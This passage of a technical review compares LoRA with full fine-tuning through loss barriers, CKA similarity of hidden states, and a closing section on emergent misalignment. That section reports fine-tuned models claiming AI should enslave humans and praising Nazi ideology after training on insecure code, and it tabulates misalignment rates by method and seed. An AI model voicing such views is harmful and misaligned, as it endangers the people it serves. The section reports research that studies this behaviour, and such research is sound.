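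The drop in accuracy could also come from how the adapters were initialized. The full fine-tuning runs started from the same pretrained weights with different random noise added, so their neurons kept the same order. The adapters started from unrelated random matrices, so two of them can learn the same function with their hidden units in a different order. Averaging them then mixes unrelated units, so the drop does not show that the adapters learned different things.

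A curved path removed the drop. Qin and colleagues joined the endpoints θ₁ and θ₂ by a quadratic Bézier curve,

φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²θ₂

and trained the middle point θ to lower the average loss along the curve. Such a curve is weaker evidence of a shared solution than a straight line, because training on the task helps to find it. Qin and colleagues concentrated on straight lines partly to avoid connections that might be trivial.

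Models the team trained on separate halves of MNLI also connected well under both methods, so connectivity does not require the models to have memorized the same examples. But it does depend on pretraining: when the team pretrained RoBERTa-base from scratch and fine-tuned it at several stages, pairs of full fine-tunes showed no drop once pretraining had passed 6,250 steps, about 5% of the computation used for BERT. The lack of a barrier may therefore be better evidence about the pretrained model than about how fine-tuning changed it.

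### Separate basins for different strategies

Full fine-tunes of the same model are not always linearly connected. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examined BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI that differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the final classifier. A model can do well on MNLI by relying on the words two sentences share. "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog", but a model that only compares words would also accept "The dog was scared by the cat". The diagnostic dataset HANS contains sentence pairs on which such shortcuts fail.

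Juneja and colleagues compared the five models that did best on the word-overlap part of HANS with the five that did worst. Models within each group were linearly connected, but the loss on ordinary MNLI examples rose when interpolating between models from different groups. The loss barrier on MNLI therefore separated models that behaved differently on the unfamiliar HANS examples.

The team grouped all the models by the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any section of the line between two models. These clusters predicted HANS scores much better than the sharpness of the loss around each model did. Models trained to recognize duplicate questions split in a similar way. As their training continued, models near the center of a cluster moved closer to it, while some near the boundary switched clusters. Differences in neuron order did not explain the split on MNLI, because the neurons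 already matched according to the alignment procedure.

The clusters also scored somewhat differently on ordinary MNLI examples, so the models did not behave exactly alike. Qin and colleagues found no such barriers between full fine-tunes on the same task, but they used a different model and repeated each comparison three times. Juneja and colleagues deliberately compared the extremes of a larger set of models, which makes a rare basin easier to find.

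If changing the seed of full fine-tuning can produce a barrier, then a barrier between one LoRA model and one fully fine-tuned model does not show that the difference in method caused it.

### Opposite behaviors without a barrier

Models in the same basin can still behave very differently. In *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 Large on positive movie reviews and another on negative ones. They generated text with models on the straight line between the two copies' weights and measured its perplexity with a larger GPT-2. Along the line, perplexity stayed stable while the probability of positive text changed smoothly. Models some way past either endpoint produced more strongly positive or negative text that was still grammatical.

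The perplexity here measures how natural the generated text looks, not how well a model fits either set of reviews. It shows that every model on the line could still write fluently, but not that the endpoints had learned the same thing. Whether a barrier appears depends on which loss one measures, and a loss that doesn't change with a difference in behavior can't be used to detect that difference.

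Rofin and colleagues attribute the smooth path to fine-tuning moving the weights only a little, so that the outputs change almost linearly with the weights. A slightly more general calculation shows why small updates tend to connect. Suppose the loss around the pretrained weights is roughly quadratic, with curvature matrix H, and let d be the difference between the two models' weights. Then

loss at the midpoint − average loss of the endpoints = −⅛ dᵀHd

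If the loss curves upward along d, the right side is negative and the loss at the midpoint is lower than the average loss at the endpoints. This holds for any d, so two updates can be perpendicular and still have no barrier between them. A barrier requires the loss to curve downward somewhere along the line. The updates from two of Nikolich and colleagues' LoRA seeds can therefore have a low cosine even though there is almost no barrier at the midpoint between them.

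### One subspace for several methods

Interpolation requires both models to have the same set of parameters, which is a problem when fine-tuning methods add different parts to a network. In *Different Tunes Played with Equal Skill*, Yi, Chen and colleagues (2022) tried to get around this by giving bottleneck adapters, LoRA and prefix-tuning a common set of coordinates. Prefix-tuning adds trained vectors to the keys and values that attention heads use.

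Yi and colleagues first trained T5-base with each method separately. For each method, they then trained one network to compress its solutions into short vectors and another to expand the vectors back into that method's parameters. While training these networks, they mixed the three methods' vectors for the same task in random proportions and required all three expanding networks to produce good solutions from the mixture. The vectors had 4 entries for one training task and 100 for 60 tasks.

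For each new task, they froze the expanding networks and trained only the short vector, through one method's network. They then fed that vector to another method's network without further training. The table shows average scores on the new tasks as a percentage of each method's score with ordinary training.

| Setting | Vector used with the method that trained it | Vector transferred to another method |
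|---|---|---|
| 4 numbers, one training task | 84.9% | 82.6% |
| 100 numbers, 60 training tasks | 88.7% | 84.7% |

Transfer worked almost perfectly from one set of movie reviews to another (100.2%) but poorly on WSC (64.9%, with the 4-number vectors), which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to.

Yi and colleagues also included full fine-tuning in one experiment on movie reviews. Full fine-tuning reached 95.8% of its usual score with a vector trained through LoRA, and LoRA reached 97.1% of its usual score with a vector trained through full fine-tuning. They conclude that all these methods may be searching one shared subspace.

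The experiment supports a weaker conclusion because the expanding networks learned to turn the same vector into a good solution for each method. The shared coordinates are therefore partly a product of this training. A dictionary could likewise give an English word and its French translation the same number even if the words share no letters. With a single training task, the networks could even learn to turn almost any vector into a good sentiment classifier, and that classifier would also work on other movie reviews. Testing random vectors would show how much of the transferred score depends on the vector.

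Guessing alone would also produce high percentages. On a yes-or-no task where ordinary training reaches 90% accuracy, guessing recovers 56% of that score. The full fine-tuning in this experiment could move only along the few directions that the expanding network allowed, so the result does not show where unrestricted fine-tuning would have ended up.

### How averaging LoRA's factors creates a barrier

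LoRA and full fine-tuning don't need learned coordinates, because both end in an ordinary weight matrix. But with LoRA, there are two ways to draw a line between models. One can interpolate the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, which gives a straight line between the weight matrices. Or one can interpolate B and A separately and then multiply them, which generally gives a curve between the same endpoints. At the midpoint, the two results differ by

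½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂) − ½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂)

The worst case is the sign flip B₂ = −B₁ and A₂ = −A₁, which gives two identical models. Interpolating the products then changes nothing, but interpolating the factors gives

((1 − λ)B₁ + λB₂)((1 − λ)A₁ + λA₂) = (1 − 2λ)² B₁A₁

A quarter of the way along the path, a quarter of the update remains. Halfway along, the update is zero and the model is the pretrained one. If fine-tuning had lowered the loss from 2.0 to 0.5, this path would show a barrier of 1.5 even though both endpoints are the same model.

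The barrier comes entirely from the factors. For example, a model with a single weight w and the loss (w − 1)² has one minimum and no barriers. If w is written as ba, the model has good solutions at b = a = 1 and b = a = −1, but the loss halfway between them is 1.

Real pairs of seeds are unlikely to be exact negatives, but averaging the factors weakens their updates too. Early in training, B is approximately −cGAᵀ, where G is the shared gradient and c is a constant. Averaging two runs' factors then gives the update

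−cGĀᵀĀ, with Ā = ½(A₁ + A₂)

If the entries of A₁ and A₂ are independent random numbers with mean zero, the entries of Ā have half their variance. Averaging the factors therefore keeps only about half of each run's movement along −G, while averaging the products keeps all of it. A model built from the averaged factors loses part of what fine-tuning added, even if both runs learned the same thing.

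A curved path can avoid this kind of barrier. Replacing B with Bg⁻¹ and A with gA leaves the product BA unchanged. If the rank r is even, g can gradually rotate the r internal coordinates in pairs from 0 to 180 degrees. This takes (B, A) to (−B, −A) without changing BA at any point. So if a barrier disappears on a curved path, the two models may simply have different factors for similar updates.

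### Barriers between LoRA models

Dold, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference*, trained rank-8 LoRA models of Qwen2.5-7B from different seeds on several question-answering tasks. They joined three models by straight lines and found a distinct peak in the training loss midway between each pair. Joining the same models by a curve with an extra trained point in each section lowered the peaks. Training the endpoints along with the rest of the curve made the path smoother still, but this no longer tests whether independently trained models connect.

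Dold and colleagues give the weights along the path as W₀ + B(t)A(t), so they interpolated the factors B and A, not the product BA. They conclude that the loss landscape between LoRA solutions is not convex. That is true in the space of factors, but the straight line between the actual weight matrices might have no barrier. Interpolating the products from the same trained models would show how much of each loss peak remains.

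In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) report lower barriers between rank-16 LoRA models. They trained three sizes of Qwen 3.5, with up to 4 billion weights, separately on mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual tasks and safety. They continued training each model to five times the number of steps that minimized its validation loss. The average barrier between pairs rose steadily with training but was still below 0.35 at the end. They suggest that LoRA's low rank keeps the models within the pretrained basin.

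A barrier of 0.35 is not negligible. If it is measured in the usual units, nats per token, perplexity at the worst point is 42% higher than the average loss of the endpoints would imply. The barrier is also a poor guide to which abilities survive averaging. When Kozodoi and colleagues averaged all five 4-billion-weight models, the averaged model solved 64.8% of GSM8K problems if the models had been trained for a quarter of the optimal duration, and 20.3% if they had been trained for five times the optimal duration. It refused 25.5% of harmful requests at the optimal duration and 6% at five times the optimal duration.

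Their barrier may not measure a peak in the loss. Kiss and colleagues specify that the usual formula assumes the two endpoint losses are about equal, and *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) warns that the comparison can mislead when they differ. Suppose a mathematics model has a loss of 0.5 on mathematics problems and a code model has a loss of 1.2. If the loss rises steadily from one to the other, there is no peak between them, but the formula subtracts the average endpoint loss, 0.85, from the highest loss, 1.2, and gives a barrier of 0.35. This apparent barrier can grow as the models specialize. Subtracting the straight line between the endpoint losses, as Juneja and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

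The studies can be reconciled because they did not measure the same thing.

| Study | Difference between the endpoints | What was averaged | Result on the straight path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Full fine-tunes, same task, different starts | All weights | No significant drop |
| Qin and colleagues | Bottleneck adapters, same task, different starts | Adapter parameters | Sharp drop |
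| Juneja and colleagues | Full fine-tunes, same task, different strategies | All weights | Barrier |
| Rofin and colleagues | Full fine-tunes, opposite sentiments | All weights | Stable perplexity |
| Dold and colleagues | LoRA, same task, different seeds | B and A separately | Barrier |
| Kozodoi and colleagues | LoRA, different domains | B and A or their product (unspecified) | Average barrier below 0.35 |

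Dold and colleagues found a distinct barrier between models trained on one task, while Kozodoi and colleagues found only a moderate one, even though their models were trained on different tasks. Dold and colleagues show their barriers only as curves in a plot, so the heights may not differ much. The starting values could also matter. If Kozodoi and colleagues started all their models from the same A, the matrices probably stayed similar, as they did in Ban and Ji's experiments. The term ¼(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂) would then be small, so averaging the factors would do little harm. Dold and colleagues used different seeds, so their models did not share a starting A.

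### Straight lines between rotations

Orthogonal fine-tuning has a similar complication, because the average of two rotations is generally not a rotation. In two dimensions, for example, the average of a rotation by 0 degrees and a rotation by 90 degrees is the matrix with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), which turns every vector by 45 degrees but also shrinks it to 71% of its length. The average of a rotation by 0 degrees and a rotation by 180 degrees is the zero matrix.

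For two rotations that differ by an angle φ in some plane, the matrix at position λ on the line between them multiplies lengths in that plane by

√(1 − 4λ(1 − λ) sin²(φ/2))

Linear interpolation between two rotations that differ by an angle φ scales vectors by cos(φ/2) at the midpoint. The matrices between the endpoints are not rotations, so the interpolated weight matrix no longer has the singular values of W₀. At the midpoint, vectors shrink by only 0.4% if the rotations differ by 10 degrees, but by 13% if they differ by 60 degrees.

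A barrier between two OFT models could thus come from shrinkage rather than from a difference in what they learned. Interpolating the matrix Q in the Cayley formula avoids the shrinkage. Any weighted average of two matrices that satisfy Qᵀ = −Q also satisfies it, so every point on the path gives a rotation. However, this path is curved in weight space. HRA has a sign problem like LoRA's, because u and −u define the same reflection but average to zero.

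When comparing OFT with another method, the path between the two models doesn't need to stay within the set of rotations. The loss is defined for any weight matrix, and a LoRA or fully fine-tuned model usually lies outside that set anyway. But the size of the shrinkage should be reported with the barrier, so that readers can judge whether the shrinkage might be causing it.

### The missing test between methods

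No published experiment appears to interpolate between a LoRA solution and a full fine-tune of the same behavior. There may also be none that interpolates to an orthogonal fine-tune, though this is less certain.

The closest available study varies the optimizer instead of the parameterization. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) pretrained small GPT-2 models with AdamW and with Muon, an optimizer that tends to make a matrix's singular values more equal. They tuned the learning rate separately for each optimizer. The models started from different random weights, so their neurons, attention heads and residual stream directions first had to be aligned.

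Even after alignment, the average barrier on a straight line between two AdamW models was 0.26 to 0.45, depending on the dataset. Adding one trained bend to the path reduced the barrier to between 0.04 and 0.06. On a bent path from an AdamW model to a Muon model, the loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55. Along the same path, the stable rank (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value) rose steadily from 61 to 140. A low-loss path can therefore connect models whose weights have different structures.

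Zhang and colleagues also constructed a tiny network in which every path between the two optimizers' solutions, even a curved one, reaches a loss of at least ½. They show that in wide two-layer networks, the solutions can belong to one connected zero-loss region. Neither result covers fine-tuning, but together they show that theory alone does not settle whether a different training method leads to a separate basin.

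A test for fine-tuning would need no alignment. Researchers could train one base model on one behavior with LoRA, full fine-tuning and OFT, using several seeds and a separately tuned learning rate for each method, and keep only models with about equal scores. Using each method's complete weight update, including LoRA's scale α/r, they would then measure the loss of

W(λ) = W₀ + (1 − λ)ΔW_LoRA + λΔW_full

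at some 25 values of λ. All the matrices should change together, since *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* found that individual layers had almost no barrier even when the whole model did. The same procedure would work for OFT, with ΔW = W₀R − W₀.

Pairs of models trained with the same method but different seeds would provide a baseline, showing how large a barrier the seed alone produces. Different learning rates alone would probably not produce a barrier, since Qin and colleagues found that fully fine-tuned models stayed connected when their learning rates differed by a factor of two or five.

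A finding of no barrier would also need a control. The researchers could train more models on a conflicting behavior and interpolate toward those. If these pairs also showed no barrier, the test would be too weak to distinguish different solutions. The researchers should also test the models along the path on unfamiliar inputs, as Juneja and colleagues did with HANS.

Interpolating could also show whether LoRA's intruder dimensions matter for the behavior. Halfway to the full fine-tune, LoRA's update is at half strength, so some intruders may no longer be among the leading singular vectors. If the model still performed the task equally well there, the behavior would not depend on those intruders being among the strongest directions.

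## Similarity of hidden states after LoRA and after full fine-tuning

Another way to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning is to feed both models the same inputs and measure how similar their hidden states are. In the most direct experiment, which used protein models, the hidden states were usually similar in early layers and less similar in later ones, but this pattern depended heavily on the pretrained model.

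The usual measure is CKA, which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. Many studies compute it only between a fine-tuned model and its pretrained base. Those scores measure how far each method moved the hidden states, but not whether both moved them in the same way. CKA is a cosine, so each score corresponds to an angle. If the LoRA model is at an angle a from the base and the fully fine-tuned model is at an angle b, the angle between the two can be anything from |a − b| to a + b.

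In Huang and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B, CKA with the pretrained model averaged 0.86 for LoRA and 0.87 for full fine-tuning, or angles of about 31 and 30 degrees. Two models with these scores could have a CKA with each other anywhere from 0.50 to nearly 1, so the scores don't show how similar the two models are to each other. That requires a direct comparison, which is informative only if the models differ enough from the pretrained model. If both scores had been 0.99, for example, the two models would have had a CKA of at least 0.96 with each other, even if their changes had nothing in common.

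### Direct comparisons in protein models

Zeisler, Clancy and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models*, compared hidden states between each pair of the pretrained, fully fine-tuned and LoRA models. They used 14 models that read proteins as sequences of amino acids and have between 8 million and 3 billion weights. For LoRA, they used QLoRA, which stores each frozen weight in only 4 bits. They trained every model with both methods on six tasks, such as predicting how brightly a fluorescent protein glows, with three seeds per method. QLoRA generally scored within 5% of full fine-tuning, but the results on two tasks varied widely.

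They then fed held-out proteins to the models and computed CKA at every layer. They present the results as curves, whose shapes the table describes.

| Pretrained model | Similarity between its full and QLoRA versions |
|---|---|
| Profluent-E1 (three sizes) | Close to 1.0 in most layers, with a modest drop at the end |
| ProtT5 | High until near the final layers |
| ProtBERT | High in the first half, lower in later layers |
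| ESM-2, 650 million weights | Much lower from the middle layers on |
| ESM-2, 3 billion weights | Fairly high through the middle, then moderate |
| ESMC (two sizes) | Falls earlier than in ESM-2, then stays moderate |
| Ankh Base | Low in early and middle layers, higher at the end |

Both methods left the early layers of nearly all the pretrained models almost unchanged, and QLoRA changed the hidden states less overall than full fine-tuning did. Zeisler and colleagues also tested how useful each layer was for the task by predicting each protein's measured value from the average for the ten other proteins with the most similar hidden states. These predictions generally improved toward the later layers under both methods, but were usually less accurate under QLoRA. The two methods thus seem to build up task information in much the same layers, but less strongly with QLoRA.

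The divergence is hard to attribute to LoRA itself. Zeisler and colleagues did not compare two full fine-tunes with different seeds, so some of the divergence could be ordinary variation between runs. Rounding the frozen weights to 4 bits also changes the hidden states before training begins.

The team also used different learning rates. On brightness and stability, it trained the 3-billion-weight ESM-2 at 5 × 10⁻⁶ with full fine-tuning and 5 × 10⁻⁵ with QLoRA, but trained the 650-million-weight model at 5 × 10⁻⁵ with both methods. The 650-million-weight model's fully fine-tuned weights may therefore have moved further, which could partly explain why its two fine-tuned versions differed more. The learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because even smaller ESM-2 models also used the higher rate for both methods on these tasks, and their versions differed less.

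Two methods can produce very similar hidden states without learning the same thing. In the largest ESM-2, the fully fine-tuned and QLoRA versions trained on solubility had nearly identical hidden states at every layer, while those trained on brightness diverged. But both methods generally did poorly on solubility, so perhaps neither changed the model much.

Late layers also change most in ordinary language models. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compared four fine-tuned models with their base models and found the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers. As its title suggests, the layers that change most are not necessarily the ones that matter most for the behavior.

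### Small weight changes that move hidden states further

The size of a weight update poorly predicts how much the hidden states change. In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted image models to new categories with at most ten training pictures per category. Full fine-tuning averaged 76.8% accuracy across 6,000 small tasks, and LoRA averaged 77.7%.

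In a 12-layer model, full fine-tuning changed each layer's weights less than LoRA did (the change had a norm of 0.01 to 0.07, compared with 0.4 to 1.0 for LoRA). But in layers 9 to 11, its hidden states were clearly less similar to the pretrained model's than LoRA's were, as measured by CKA.

This is possible because the length of ΔW counts all input directions equally, while ΔW affects the hidden states only along directions present in real inputs. LoRA's random starting matrix can make the update longer along directions that are rare in those inputs. Full fine-tuning can also change every matrix slightly, and these changes can add up over the layers, whereas LoRA usually adapts only some of the matrices.

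Luo and colleagues interpret the larger shift as a more thorough adaptation to the task. Their accuracy figures don't support this, since LoRA scored slightly higher while moving the hidden states less. They also compared each fine-tuned model only with its base model, which doesn't show whether the two methods moved the hidden states in the same direction.

Whether LoRA moves hidden states less than full fine-tuning probably depends on the settings. Huang and colleagues found almost no difference between the two methods. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) found that LoRA generally changed CLIP's attention patterns less, but it used the same learning rates for both methods. LoRA often needs a rate about ten times higher, so the smaller change may be due to less effective training.

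### Comparing only what the updates add

A fine-tuned model's hidden states consist mostly of what the pretrained model already computed. In *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025), a LoRA model had a CKA of 0.998 with its base. If two models each have a CKA of 0.998 with the same base, their CKA with each other must be at least 0.99, regardless of what they learned.

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) measured the adapter's contribution separately from the complete hidden states. The adapted models' complete hidden states always had a CKA above 0.93 with those of the base model. But at layer 18, the adapter's contribution alone had a CKA of only 0.05 to 0.08 with the base model's hidden states. The adapter had added something with a very different structure, which barely lowered the CKA of the complete states.

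*Model Merging with SVD to Tie the Knots* (KnOTS, 2024) had already used CKA on updates alone to investigate why averaging models for different tasks works better after full fine-tuning than after LoRA. It took CLIP image models trained on different classification tasks and computed the output of each update, ΔWx, for the same inputs x. CKA between the outputs for different tasks was very high after full fine-tuning and much lower after LoRA. The paper suggests that each rank-16 LoRA update can use only a small subspace, and that different tasks lead to different subspaces.

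The difference in rank could produce much of this pattern without any shared learning. Suppose the inputs to a layer vary equally along k directions, and two updates of rank R are random and unrelated. The CKA between their outputs is then about

1 / (1 + k/R)

With k = 50, this gives 0.94 for full-rank updates to a layer 768 wide, and 0.24 for updates of rank 16. Two random full-rank matrices produce similar arrangements of the same inputs because each roughly preserves the original arrangement, whereas a random rank-16 matrix preserves it less accurately. Real full fine-tuning updates also have a high rank. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites Biderman and colleagues' finding that capturing 90% of the variance in these updates takes 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter. The KnOTS comparison would need random updates of matching rank as a control.

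KnOTS also compared updates for different tasks within each method, while the question here is whether different methods make the same change when trained on the same task. LoRA updates for two tasks could differ greatly even if each closely matched the full fine-tuning update for its own task. Full fine-tuning updates could also be similar across tasks and still differ from every LoRA update.

A better comparison would subtract the base model's hidden states from those of each fine-tuned model and compare the two changes on the same inputs. Ying and colleagues did this for LoRA runs with different seeds. Pairs of runs like these would be a natural baseline for the same measurement between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

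### Simple features and familiar features

Two models can also have similar hidden states on ordinary test data while relying on different features of the input. *On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning*, a paper for ICLR 2026, proposes that the two methods differ systematically in which features they use. It reports that full fine-tuning has a strong tendency to learn simple features regardless of the task (a "simplicity bias"), while LoRA tends to use features that were already common in the pretraining data (a "similarity bias").

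A small example shows how this could let two models agree on all their training data and disagree elsewhere. Suppose a model learns to recognize positive film reviews, and every positive review in the training set happens to end with a made-up tag. Let z₁ be 1 if the tag is present and −1 if not, and let z₂ be 1 if the wording is favorable and −1 if not. The model computes

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂

and calls the review positive if the result is above zero. In the training data, z₁ and z₂ are always equal, so the result depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂. A model with weights (2, 0) and a model with weights (0, 2) give identical outputs.

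The tag is simple to detect but new to the model, while favorable wording is more complex but familiar from pretraining. If the proposed biases hold, full fine-tuning would make the model rely more on the tag, and LoRA would make it rely more on the wording. Given a hostile review that ends with the tag, the fully fine-tuned model would then output 2 and the LoRA model −2. Comparing hidden states on ordinary reviews might not reveal this difference, because both models could represent the tag and the wording in the same way and differ only in which one they use for the answer.

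Some earlier evidence only partly fits the similarity bias. *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) cites a suggestion that LoRA amplifies features the model learned in pretraining but did not emphasize. These are not necessarily the most common features. The paper's own analysis of a simplified network shows that stronger pretraining can slow LoRA down, so a good starting point doesn't always make a feature easier to learn.

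Juneja and colleagues found that how much their fully fine-tuned BERT models relied on the word-overlap shortcut varied with the random seed. So if full fine-tuning has a bias toward simple features, that bias doesn't determine the outcome of every run.

LoRA and full fine-tuning can also differ in their effects beyond the trained task. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied how a model can pick up another model's hidden preference by training on its seemingly unrelated outputs. The preference transferred with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning on the same amount of data. Transfer weakened steadily as the LoRA rank increased from 1 to 256, even with the learning rate tuned at each rank. This fits the idea that restricting the update changes which features a model learns, but the experiments did not test whether those features were common in pretraining.

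The methods can differ even on the training examples. In *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), LoRA training raised the loss on sentence pairs whose labels human annotators disagreed about, while full fine-tuning lowered it. Full fine-tuning also gave far more confident predictions, so part of the difference may be that it fitted the training data more closely.

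*Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) measured how far fine-tuning shifted hidden states in a biased direction and compared this with changes in biased output. The relationship it found in fully fine-tuned models was also visible in LoRA models from the same three families. One detector can therefore be used for both methods, though this doesn't show that the underlying changes were the same.

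### What a CKA score can hide

CKA has weaknesses that affect all these comparisons, including a bias when samples are small. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the standard score approaches 1 even for unrelated random data when there are many more features than samples. For example, two unrelated random tables, each with 400 inputs and 4,096 features, score about 0.91. A corrected version of CKA removes this bias. Comparing the hidden states of individual tokens, as Zeisler and colleagues did, also helps because it gives many more samples.

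Another weakness is that CKA ignores rotations and reflections, as *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) notes. A reflection can reverse a model's behavior without changing the score. Suppose a model answers yes or no according to the sign of its hidden state along one direction. Flipping that sign for every state reverses every answer, but the CKA between the original and flipped states is still exactly 1.

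Models fine-tuned from the same base model have hidden states in the same coordinates, so researchers can detect such changes by also computing the ordinary cosine similarity between those states, or between the shifts that fine-tuning caused in them.

Orthogonal fine-tuning can produce a CKA score below 1 because it rotates a layer's input rather than its output. If the pretrained matrix stretches some directions more than others, rotating the input changes how much the matrix stretches each part of it, and CKA can detect this. The score would stay at 1 if the matrix stretched all directions equally, because the output would only rotate.

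A few strong directions can also dominate the score. According to *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024), the effect of a direction on CKA grows with the square of its variance. Suppose one direction holds half of the variance in the hidden states and 100 others share the rest equally. If the strong direction stays the same and all 100 others change to unrelated ones, CKA is still

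0.5² / (0.5² + 100 × 0.005²) ≈ 0.99

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found such lopsided hidden states in certain language models, where one or two directions account for 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, single entries of the hidden state reach about 8,000, while in Llama-3-8B the largest are 30 to 40. The same CKA could therefore indicate different amounts of change in the two models. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) reduces this problem by removing the five dimensions with the highest variance before computing CKA.

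The directions that CKA neglects can matter for behavior, as learned steering vectors also suggest. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes tests that removed directions from the hidden states of BERT and an image classifier. CKA similarity was still high after accuracy had dropped by more than 15 percent. In a similar test on an image classifier, *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) found that CKA changed by more than the difference between two seeds only when removal reached 99%, averaged over the first and last layers. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) suggests that this low sensitivity may help explain why CKA poorly tracks errors on unfamiliar data, where LoRA and full fine-tuning are most likely to differ.

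A low CKA can also be misleading. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that adding irrelevant noise can lower the CKA between otherwise identical hidden states. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), language models were successfully trained to have a low CKA with other models while their outputs stayed very similar. The divergence that Zeisler and colleagues found in later layers could therefore include differences that have little effect on the models' predictions. Testing this would require changing those hidden states and checking whether the predictions change.

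## Emergent misalignment taught by LoRA and by full fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no comment on its flaws. Afterwards, about 20% of the model's answers to selected questions unrelated to code were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans and praise for Nazi ideology. Before this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching.

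Emergent misalignment is useful for comparing fine-tuning methods because the training data don't specify how the model should answer unrelated questions. Models trained with LoRA and with full fine-tuning could learn the same coding habit but answer those questions differently. Researchers have also found candidate directions in the residual stream, called persona directions, that seem to control the misbehavior. They can measure how far each method moves a model along such a direction, and add or remove the direction to see whether the behavior changes.

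Drake and Eberstadt (2026) ran the most direct test of this kind so far in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*. They found that training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA produced broad misalignment, while full fine-tuning on the same data produced almost none. The two methods also moved the hidden states differently along a persona direction. But because the models behaved differently, these results don't show that the two methods can produce the same behavior through different internal changes. Training on bad medical advice produced similar misalignment rates under both methods, but the paper does not compare the internal changes in that case.

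### Insecure code in Qwen2.5-32B

Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a base model and an instruct version of it, which had been further trained to follow instructions. They trained each on insecure code or, as a control, on secure code for the same requests. LoRA used rank 32 and adapted all linear layers. Every run made one pass over 6,000 examples, and they ran each condition with five seeds.

Each model then answered eight questions unrelated to code, usually 100 times per question. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The table shows the share of misaligned answers after training on insecure code.

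| Seed | LoRA, instruct | Full, instruct | LoRA, base | Full, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.75% | 0.12% | 4.00% | 0.00% |
| 1 | 5.12% | 0.62% | 1.75% | 0.12% |
| 2 | 5.50% | 0.75% | 3.12% | 0.00% |
| 3 | 2.88% | 0.00% | 1.62% | 0.00% |
| 4 | 0.12% | 0.00% | 0.88% | 0.12% |

After training on secure code, the share was at most 0.5% with full fine-tuning. With LoRA it was at most 0.25% for the instruct model and 1.5% for the base model.

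The results depend heavily on the seed. With seed 4, the LoRA instruct model misbehaved no more than its secure-code control, so an experiment using only that seed would have shown almost no difference between the methods.

The result may also be specific to this model. In the 7-billion and 14-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5, LoRA on insecure code produced at most about 2% misaligned answers at any rank. In a single-seed test on the coding version of the 32-billion-weight model, the difference was in the same direction as in the main result, with 16 of 400 answers misaligned after LoRA (4%) and 1 of 160 after full fine-tuning (0.6%).

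### Learning rates and answers in code

The misalignment rates of LoRA and full fine-tuning clearly differed, and the size of the gap depends partly on how the models are trained and how misalignment is counted. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, but in the main runs its rate was lower, at 10⁻⁵ compared with 2 × 10⁻⁵. Full fine-tuning also ended with a higher training loss. Drake and Eberstadt varied the learning rate of full fine-tuning for the instruct model at one seed.

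| Learning rate | Final training loss | Misaligned answers out of 800 | Coherent prose answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.277 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.202 | 1 | 87 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.178 | 7 | 429 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.159 | 6 | 196 |

Each reduction in the learning rate lowered the loss, so the main full fine-tuning runs probably used too high a rate. The full fine-tuning run at 3 × 10⁻⁶ is the fairest comparison with LoRA. LoRA runs with the same training script ended at a loss of 0.159 to 0.167, and the instruct model then gave 28 misaligned answers out of 800, compared with six after that full fine-tuning run. A gap therefore remains at about equal loss, though the evidence comes from one seed.

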